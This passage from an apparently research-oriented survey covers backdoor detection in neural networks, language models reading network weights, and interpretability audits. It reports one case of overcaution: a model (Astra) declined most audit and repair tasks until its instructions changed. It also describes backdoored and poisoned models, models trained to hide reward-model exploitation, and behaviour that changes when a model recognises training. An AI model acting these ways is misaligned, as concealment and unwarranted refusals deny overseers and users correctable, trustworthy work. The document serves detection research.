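If B has 16 columns, ΔW is a sum of at most 16 rank-one matrices, each for one direction in the input. Their strengths are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW. A simple rule such as "when the trigger appears, give this output" may need only one direction, so it can make σ₁ unusually large compared with the rest. One measure of this is the concentration

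σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

With four singular values of 1, the concentration is 0.25. If training raises the first to 5, it becomes 0.625.

In tiny backdoored transformers, Kabra and colleagues found signs of a similar dominant direction in the matrix that produces an attention layer's values. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found that in backdoored image classifiers, the final-layer weights for the class that the trigger produces often looked clearly different from those for the other classes.

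*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers have larger weights, as they might because they must react strongly to a small trigger. Average weight size was no better than guessing at identifying the backdoored networks. A detector given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes contained some information, but Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

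### Training and scoring a detector

Researchers build a backdoor detector much as they build an accuracy predictor, except that they plant backdoors in some of the example networks and fit the formula to give a suspicion score. The detector flags a network when its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Suppose three clean models score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two backdoored ones score 0.5 and 0.9. Flagging every model that scores above 0.4 gives a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive but misses one of the backdoored models.

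AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### The TrojAI competitions

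Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In each round, teams received networks labelled as clean or backdoored and submitted a detector. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran the detectors on networks the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

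One team, which included Michael Mahoney, used statistics such as the mean, the largest value and the eigenvalues of each layer's weights. Huster and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the weights themselves, using the 1,000 that best distinguished clean from backdoored networks when each was considered alone. The table shows the AUROC of both methods and of the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard in 2024.

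| Round | What the networks do | Weight statistics | Huster and colleagues | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Find objects in images | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classify images | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Detect malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Find objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Act in simulated environments | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answer questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
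| 16 | Act in simulated environments | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Detect malware | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Detect malware | 0.72 | – | – |

These are good results for methods that never run the network. The exception for Huster and colleagues was round 13, in which the test networks had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training networks. But a change of trigger doesn't always make detection fail. In their own experiment with small clothing classifiers, detectors trained on one type of trigger scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on another.

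The order of the hidden units matters here, as it does for predicting accuracy. Huster and colleagues sorted each layer's weights by size to remove its effect. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 1.00 for ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets that all started from the same pretrained network. Those networks probably still had their units in roughly the same order, so sorting threw away useful information.

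The method generally needed about 50 networks with the same architecture to train on, which would be very expensive for large language models. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small networks and got much worse on large, complex ones. A likely reason is that a network with far more weights than its task requires can store a backdoor as many tiny changes. But larger networks also produce more statistics, so a detector needs more examples to learn from, and the two effects are hard to separate.

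Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would activate a backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the networks grew. The only method that exceeded 0.8 in round 13 used it. However, it takes a lot of computation and requires running the network.

In a round on language models, the four best entries all had an AUROC of 1.0, but when evaluators later tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, detection fell to about chance in the worst case. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar change reduced the median AUROC by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas the programme left open.

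### Adapters and unfamiliar attacks

Adapters are easier to check than complete models because they contain only the changes to a known base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three language models with two to three billion weights. They took five statistics, including concentration, from each of the four attention matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. Each detector learned from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and then classified 50 of each without error.

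However, the test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the training adapters. The most informative statistic also differed between the three models, so the detectors hadn't found one universal sign of a backdoor. Measures of overall size were the least informative in this study, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on their own. But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple size measures perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for another small model. The trace a backdoor leaves in the weights seems to depend a lot on how researchers made the adapters.

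Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested this more directly, mostly on adapters for Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights. Their detector calculates 16 statistics for every attention head in every layer. On new adapters with attacks it had been trained on, its AUROC was 0.9986. When they left one attack out of the training set and tested the detector on it, the AUROC ranged from 0.635 to 0.998. Leaving out AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, reduced it to 0.26, so the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

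The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did much worse in this study, with an average AUROC of 0.47 on left-out attacks. Even when it had trained on the same attack, it scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 for three attacks on news classification. Pitzalis and colleagues used a version with five statistics instead of 20, which may explain part of the difference, but the result still shows that a method with a perfect score on one collection can do badly on another. Kabra and colleagues saw the same pattern in tiny transformers, where a hand-made detector scored 0.93 on one type of backdoor and about 0.5 or lower on two others.

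Pitzalis and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.998 on adapters for the largest base model in these tests, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, again with a familiar attack. This result is encouraging for websites that host adapters, but it provides little evidence about a complete model from an unknown developer, for which there may be no clean version to compare with.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

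Researchers usually test detectors on about equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. In practice, backdoors are probably rare, so a much larger share of the detectors' alarms would be false.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 models on a website have a backdoor, and a detector has a true positive rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 20%. Kabra and colleagues reported these rates for a language model that reads the weights of tiny transformers. The detector catches 94 of the backdoored models but also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Of its 2,074 alarms, only 4.5% are right. In general, if a share π of models have a backdoor, and the true and false positive rates are t and f, the probability that an alarm is right is

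πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The detector would still help decide which models to examine first. The flagged models are about a fifth of the total and contain 94% of the backdoors, while fewer than one in 1,000 of the others has one. But the website couldn't reasonably remove a model because of an alarm alone. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

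Establishing a rate that low takes a large test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters for each base model, but by the rule of three, the actual false positive rate could still be 6%. At that rate, if 1% of adapters had a backdoor, about 14% of the flagged adapters would have one. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Pitzalis and colleagues chose theirs using the number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a website wouldn't know.

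Some false alarms point to real problems. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker might be able to exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it. This kind of alarm is useful to someone who wants a safe model, but it isn't evidence that the developer did anything malicious.

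### The cryptographic limit

Better statistics can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, for certain kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors can't be detected efficiently even by someone with all the weights.

This limit doesn't apply to every way of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who control only the labels of the training examples, which covers most of the backdoors studied in language models. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training can learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could therefore learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, Kaneko found no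 backdoor that both worked and resisted this reconstruction.

The argument assumes that the defender already has inputs that activate the backdoor, and getting them is usually the hard part. It applies, for instance, to working out the trigger rule after an incident, but it doesn't help determine whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

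Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To find x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels, so the answer is still x + y. The program is right all three times in about 61% of attempts (0.85³), and the user can repeat the procedure with new values of u and take the most common answer. An attacker would gain nothing by corrupting the answer to one particular question, because the user never relies on that answer.

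Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine learning problems, provided the correct answers are close to a function with a suitable structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for the correct replies to a chatbot's users, so these methods are far from a defence for language models. They also require running the model on many inputs, and need only black-box access to it.

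More practical methods work on the weights but come without a proof. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the directions of an adapter's changes to realign them with the trusted base model. The adjustment took less than 20 seconds to construct and suppressed five kinds of backdoor in adapters for three models, while largely preserving their normal performance. Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about removal in general. In TrojAI, the available methods could weaken a backdoor, but the defender could never be sure it was gone.

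### Checking each input as it arrives

Another option is to wait until someone uses the model and check whether the input activates a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this at ARC as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
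3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x*, and on at most a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's outputs, lets them vote on the given input, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. This works because the samples rarely include an input where the attacker changed the output,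 so the new functions mostly learn the original behaviour.

A defender with realistic computing time can do something similar whenever the functions are easy to learn from examples. For general programs, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Defence can also be easier than learning. The paper's example is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer.

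If the inputs are random bit strings, only one in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf k questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore involves a deep leaf, and ordinary inputs rarely get that far. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs reach a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The defender only has to follow the given input through the tree and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long.

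Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. It evaluates the tree only on the submitted input. They would like to find similar defences for neural networks, but so far they have few examples of any kind.

Christiano and colleagues are more concerned about a model that behaves well when it recognises signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. No attacker plants this behaviour, and nothing ensures that its trigger is random, so the results of the game don't carry over directly. Training new functions and taking a vote would also be a doubtful defence, since a similar training process produced the problem. Unlike the defender in the game, however, the model's developer would have access to the whole training process, including the data. They think this access may be enough to detect the trigger even if the weights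 are too obscure to interpret.

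## Can a language model read another network's weights?

A backdoor detector gives a suspicion score, but an evaluator usually wants a description of what the network does. A network's file is a list of numbers, so a language model can take it as input and answer questions about it in words. Researchers have trained language models to do this, and since November 2026 have also tried general-purpose ones. These models can recognise some small networks but are much worse at explaining what an unfamiliar one does.

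### Models trained to read weights

*Learning to interpret weight differences in language models* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a language model to describe in words how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) changed its own weights. The model has to run to produce this description, which covers only the changes from an earlier version.

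The Weight Oracles of Kabra and colleagues use Qwen 2.5, an open language model with three billion weights, to read the complete weights of a different network. A small trained layer turns each row of that network's weight matrices into a vector as long as Qwen's token embeddings and marks which matrix the row came from. Qwen then receives these vectors together with a question in words.

Kabra and colleagues first tested whether Qwen could use a network's weights by training it to predict the outputs of one-layer transformers that sort four-token texts into ten classes. Qwen learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, but its accuracy stalled at 45% when it had to compute a whole MLP block. A classifier could reach the same accuracy using only the block's input, without the MLP's weights. Accuracy on unseen networks rose to 99% when Qwen did only the multiplications and ordinary code did the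 rest. Code can also do the multiplications exactly, so this result shows only that a language model can learn to work with weights supplied in this form.

They then trained Qwen to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or whether one path through its attention layer dominates. The training networks had various deliberate defects but no backdoors. To score a new network, they asked Qwen 13 of the questions and averaged how suspicious the answers were. The AUROC was 0.93 for backdoors triggered by a token in the first position, and 0.81 on a mixture that also included triggers in the last position, much fainter backdoors, and backdoors trained to evade statistical detectors. The AUROC for each type was between 0.74 and 0.89, so the oracle held up better than the hand-made detectors when the attack changed.

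This is a good result for an oracle that wasn't trained on backdoors, but some of the networks it was trained on had a similar defect. They had learned to favour a certain class whenever a certain token appeared. The oracle also seems to rely more on the size and balance of the weights than on what they compute. Starting from the version of Qwen that had learned to simulate networks reduced the AUROC on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller detector, trained on the same defects, would do as well as a language model.

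The networks had about 2,000 weights, not counting embeddings. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in complete matrices will become impractical for networks with more than a few million weights.

### What the first layer gives away

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text. Astra is a general-purpose model that had no special training and used no tools. Four of the networks each played a simple version of an arcade game, and Astra named all four games without being given a list of candidates. It identified the Breakout network from its 17,253 weights with a stated confidence of 99%. It also recognised whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles.

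The first layer of the game networks is unusually easy to read, and it contains 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. Each input stands for one square of a 10 × 10 board and one kind of object, such as the player's piece or an obstacle, and the prompt labelled the kinds. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to measure the size of the weights leaving each input, then plotted the results as a heatmap of the board. The heatmaps show Breakout's paddle as a line along the bottom, as well as Pac-Man's maze. Goworek and colleagues explain that this is a by-product of training. An input that is never active gets no training signal and keeps its small starting weights, so the heatmap roughly shows where objects appeared.

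Astra may be good at finding pictures in lists of numbers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the raw colour values of a small image without the width or height, and it correctly guessed that the image was a jack of spades.

When Goworek and colleagues repeated the game test, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within each matrix, so they were using the weights. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026) reported that a much smaller open model could also do the task. Goworek and colleagues found that this model was right in 38% of 132 attempts, compared with 15% when the weights were shuffled.

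The researchers also trained networks on three games outside the original test. Astra mostly recovered the layout but missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes where moles appear, and in an earlier network that used only six holes, it found exactly those six. But it incorrectly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the action that whacks them.

The example network shows why a heatmap can't reveal the rules. In y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the weights leaving x₁ are (1, 1) and those leaving x₂ are (1, −1). Both pairs have size √2, so the heatmap stays the same if x₁ and x₂ swap roles, even though the function changes.

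Astra could both read and write networks, so Takehi and colleagues call the activity weight-space programming. The network it wrote to play Breakout scored 517. A network of the same architecture scored 25 after conventional training, but Goworek and colleagues think that baseline was weak. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that writing a network, which means turning a planned strategy into weights, doesn't show an understanding of weights produced by training.

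The same caution applies to the game network. Two language models translated it into Python programs that matched its moves in all 49,189 test positions, but Astra had written the network, leaving about 96% of the weights at zero. Training changes nearly all the weights, so a trained network could be much harder to translate.

### Recognition and memory

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained four networks to play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no layout on a board, so that the first layer's weights would not form a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts without tools. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them to what it recalled about where those games store positions. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found bytes with large weights but recalled no matching memory map, and it was wrong all five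 times. It read the weights to some extent to find the bytes, but named the game largely from what it recalled.

Kundu then tried to disguise four networks for simple control tasks by adding unused inputs and outputs. The new shape happened to match LunarLander, a standard benchmark, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With different padding, it named another benchmark of the matching shape in 21 of 28. Claude did use the weights to some extent, since it recognised all ten untrained networks included as controls. But when asked what a trained network had been trained on, it often gave the most familiar answer that fitted the shape.

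Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same tendency with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It mistook a classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs. Some of its more technical observations were accurate. For example, it worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps.

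CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal, always in the same order. Ahmed reordered one network's outputs, which doesn't change how it processes an image. Claude still found that four of the outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so all the names were wrong. Even a reader that never made a mistake would have this limitation, because the weights can show that two outputs are similar, but what an output means depends on how people labelled the training data.

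In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) gave three language models the 2,730 weights of networks that classify recordings of brain activity, and asked them to choose the networks' task from six candidates. The best model scored 33%, little better than its 29% on control networks that had learned no real task.

Varam and colleagues also planted faults in networks and asked the models to repair them using code, without running the networks. Two of the models found and largely undid changes that left unusual weights, such as one filter multiplied by 20. No model could repair a network whose two outputs had been swapped. That network looks ordinary because it would be correct if the class labels were also swapped. When the models could run other networks on heart recordings, two of the three identified every hidden recording fault that had misled those networks.

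*Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (Alvi and Arróyave, 2026) reports useful results from having language models write small networks that predict the properties of alloys and crystals. The language models were less successful at reading and editing networks trained elsewhere.

### Finding a sycophantic or poisoned model

For safety, whether a language model can find a bad tendency matters more than whether it can recognise a familiar task. Takehi and colleagues prepared pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, in which one model was sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with the user. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights. It succeeded for all three pairs once it could see attention patterns on prompts it had written, which required running the models. Maier notes that guessing would get all three pairs right one time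 in eight.

Kundu made three similar pairs of models, and Claude identified the sycophantic model in all six attempts without running it. Claude used Python to calculate tables from the weights showing what each attention head copies, similar to the OV tables described earlier. In the sycophantic models, some late heads copied answer labels such as "A" or "B" more strongly, as one would expect of a model that repeats the answer a user suggests.

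This success is encouraging, but the task suited the method. Kundu had trained one model in each pair to repeat the user's suggestion, which was often a single letter. Kundu also supplied the embeddings and vocabulary that Claude needed to calculate the tables, and it isn't clear whether Astra had the same information. Two attempts on the same pair also aren't independent, and getting three pairs right could again be luck.

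Claude's account of where the sycophancy lay is less certain than its choice of model. Kundu tested whether the heads Claude named from the weights paid much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model, and none did. Kundu didn't directly test the claim that these heads copied labels more strongly. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named heads that passed the attention test in all six attempts.

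Goworek and colleagues tested Astra on two poisoned models, each with 190 million weights. Astra identified the model poisoned throughout training in all ten runs. For the model poisoned by extra training at the end, it was right in seven of ten runs, and someone guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. The second model was harder to spot because it differed from the clean one only by small changes spread across all the weights.

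They also trained adapters that gave a model different personalities. Astra picked out the malicious one, which made the model lie or run a scam, in 23 of 32 cases. That would be unlikely by chance if the cases were independent, but they involved only four different adapters. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, with 13 of 32 correct at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one.

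Astra never found a backdoor's trigger or correctly described the harmful behaviour in these tests. It was also told in advance that one of the two models or adapters was bad, whereas someone auditing a single unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether it was.

### Reading or calculating?

Reading every weight as text soon becomes impractical as networks grow. Kundu measured about 2.6 tokens per weight in the most compact format, so a network with seven billion weights would take about 18 billion tokens. A language model has to choose which of those weights to read, or use code to analyse them.

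In the most publicised result of Takehi and colleagues, Astra repaired a fault that made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, repeat itself endlessly. The repair raised the model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. It relied on code, and Astra could also run the model a limited number of times. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, treats this as the main example of a result that readers could mistake for reading raw weights.

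In Kundu's replication, Claude achieved a similar improvement with a different edit. Astra had weakened a signal inside the model that seemed to cause the loops, while Claude changed the output layer, partly by making the choice of words more random. Since two different edits can have nearly the same effect, a successful repair isn't strong evidence that the language model correctly explained the fault.

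Liu and Yang separated reading from calculating. Their networks predicted a patient's risk of dying within a month of a brain haemorrhage. Most had 20 inputs, including ten laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, which ranged from 0 to 10. These values were invented, so medical knowledge couldn't help with them.

Each network had learned at most one planted relationship. One was a threshold, which added

0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)

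to the log-odds of death, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. It has no effect up to l₃ = 6, but at l₃ = 9 it adds 2.7, which multiplies the odds by about 15. The other was an interaction, which raised the risk only if l₅ and l₈ were both high. Astra had to write a simple formula that imitated the network. Liu and Yang counted the relationship as found if the formula had an effect in the right direction and at least half as strong as the network's.

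The table shows how often Astra succeeded. The calculator was a Python tool that let Astra run the network on inputs of its choice. One version also gave it the weights. The runs without tools used a one-sentence system instruction.

| Weights in the network | No tools, threshold | No tools, interaction | Calculator with weights | Calculator without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | – |
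| 1,217 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On the smallest networks, Astra did more than recognise a pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two networks with 105 weights and reversed the signs of half the units, without changing the function. Astra found the same relationships as before, with almost the same strengths.

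For a network with 3,457 weights, Astra's estimates of the interaction ranged from zero to 2.4 times its true strength. When Astra couldn't carry out its planned calculation, it worked out how the output changed near one typical patient and assumed the same rate of change held elsewhere. For the planted interaction, the slope at l₅ = l₈ = 5 is 0.4 with respect to each value, so this linear estimate adds 1.2 to the log-odds when l₅ rises from 5 to 8. But the true effect of that rise is almost zero if l₈ is close to 0.

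With the calculator, the model estimated the relationship's strength to within 15% of the true value in all 39 runs, and it raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered, not access to the weights.

This is convincing for the task tested, but both versions of the calculator could run the network. The experiment therefore shows that the weights added nothing once Astra could make unlimited queries. It didn't test how well Astra could do with the weights and code but no forward passes. Kundu's sycophancy test is closer to that condition, and Claude did well in it.

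Liu and Yang also tested a more realistic audit. They trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. With the calculator, Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six runs, again with or without the weights. A simple script found nearly the same group in less than a second, although it put the age cutoff at 70 instead of 65. The script's designers knew what kind of group to look for, whereas Astra had to design its own search.

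When Astra had no tools, its refusal rate depended heavily on the instructions. It declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. Counting the refusals as failures would have underestimated what the model could do, although some of its answers under the new instructions were wrong.

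### Smooth effects and rare triggers

If these results held for all networks, an outside auditor would have little reason to ask for the weights. A developer could keep them secret and let the auditor run the model. Liu and Yang suggest this for routine audits of clinical models, where it seems reasonable.

However, the planted effects were easy to find by running the network. The threshold affects about 40% of patients, and l₅ and l₈ are both above 5 for about 25%. A thousand random patients would include about 40 from the group with understated deaths. The effects are also fairly smooth, so the network's outputs on some inputs help in choosing which nearby inputs to try next.

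A backdoor can lack both of these properties. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, each either −1 or 1, and one of its hidden units computes

ReLU(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ − 99),

where every s is also −1 or 1. If all the inputs match the pattern s, the sum is 100 and the unit outputs 1. A single mismatch reduces the sum to 98, so the unit outputs 0. It is therefore active for only one of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible inputs, and an input with 99 correct values gives no sign of being close. No realistic number of queries would find the trigger. Anyone with the file could read it directly from the signs of the unit's weights.

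Training doesn't usually store a backdoor this neatly. It can spread the change over many weights, as in the language model that Goworek and colleagues poisoned after its main training. Some cryptographic backdoors can't be detected efficiently even with access to all the weights. Examining the weights therefore doesn't guarantee finding a rare trigger, but it may reveal evidence that a practical number of queries would miss.

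Liu and Yang cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat that supports this on a small scale. Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks for planning radiotherapy and named the planted flaw in 16 of 18. It did worse when it could only make a limited number of queries. Liu and Yang attribute the results to the limits on computation and queries, not to whether the weights are visible. Detecting a rare trigger would take an impossibly large number of queries. A better test for backdoors would plant one in a trained language model and compare an auditor that has the weights and code with one that can only make queries.

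## Do interpretability audits find what tests miss?

Researchers have also compared interpretability audits with tests on hidden behaviours other than rare backdoors. They plant a behaviour in a language model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Auditors who can see inside the model mostly study its activations, not its weights. Activations exist only while the model runs on some input, so these audits add to testing but can't replace it.

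Auditors look inside a network because its activations can contain information that never reaches the output. In the experiments so far, tools that read or change activations have helped auditors find some planted behaviours, but better prompting has usually helped more.

### Reading and changing activations

For the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both give y = 2, so someone who sees only the outputs can't tell the two inputs apart. The hidden activations (h₁, h₂) differ, with values of (1.5, 0.5) for the first input and (0.5, 1.5) for the second.

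A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts a property of the input or of the model's behaviour. Here the probe h₁ − h₂ gives 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, so its sign matches that of x₂. It fails for an input like (−1, 0.5), which switches both units off. In a language model, the activations at one position are thousands of numbers, and the property might be whether a statement is false. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples, so they have to know in advance which property they are looking for.

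Sparse autoencoders are more useful to an auditor who has no hypothesis yet. They approximate each list of activations h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, the directions d come from training on many activations, and most of the strengths f are zero for any given input. A person or a language model labels each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. The auditor then runs the model on a prompt and reads off the labels of the active features. If the dictionary has no direction for some concept, the concept ends up in the approximation error, where the auditor won't see it.

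Steering changes the activations during a forward pass, usually by adding a fixed vector. Researchers often compute this vector by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. In the example, adding (1, −1) to the hidden activations raises the probe's reading by 2 but doesn't change y, which is h₁ + h₂. The activations contain the sign of x₂ for these two inputs, but the network's output doesn't depend on that sign. A probe alone therefore can't show whether a network uses the information the probe detects.

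The newest tools are language models trained to describe activations in words. An Activation Oracle answers questions about them, and a natural-language autoencoder writes an explanation of the activations at a single token. An auditor can read these descriptions much faster than a list of features, but they may be plausible but wrong. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, one such tool may confabulate, and Anthropic treats a concept as solid evidence if it comes up consistently at different positions. This check helps against random errors, but less so if the describing model tends to make the same mistake everywhere.

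### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known auditing experiment is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train language models with reward models, which are networks that score answers and have flaws. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about a list of these flaws and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited listed flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

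Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its internals and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that led the model to reveal it. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is evidence for giving auditors more than black-box access, but it doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the successful teams also had the training data, which described the flaws. The sample was also small, with only four teams, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

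### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the experiment repeatable by using a language model as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, mainly in the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, training two on conversations that demonstrated it and two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained one model of each pair to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and gave the other stronger training that also penalised confessions.

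The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used no activations:

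- Text completion, where the model continues raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, where the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, raised it to 51.6%.

In all three cases, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the auditor used the same tools without the helper, it succeeded between 34.5% and 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

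The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, Activation Oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations from a middle layer. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate overall, at 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

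The averages hide some large differences. In one version of the model that was sceptical about specific laws to regulate AI, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with Activation Oracles. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. But text completion and prefilling with the helper each found it in 15 runs.

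Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped reveal this behaviour. User sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the model repeatedly generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. Three of the white-box tools analysed activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts seemed to come from an Anthropic researcher, the activations probably contained little trace of the behaviour. Ordinary tests can also miss behaviour that their prompts don't trigger.

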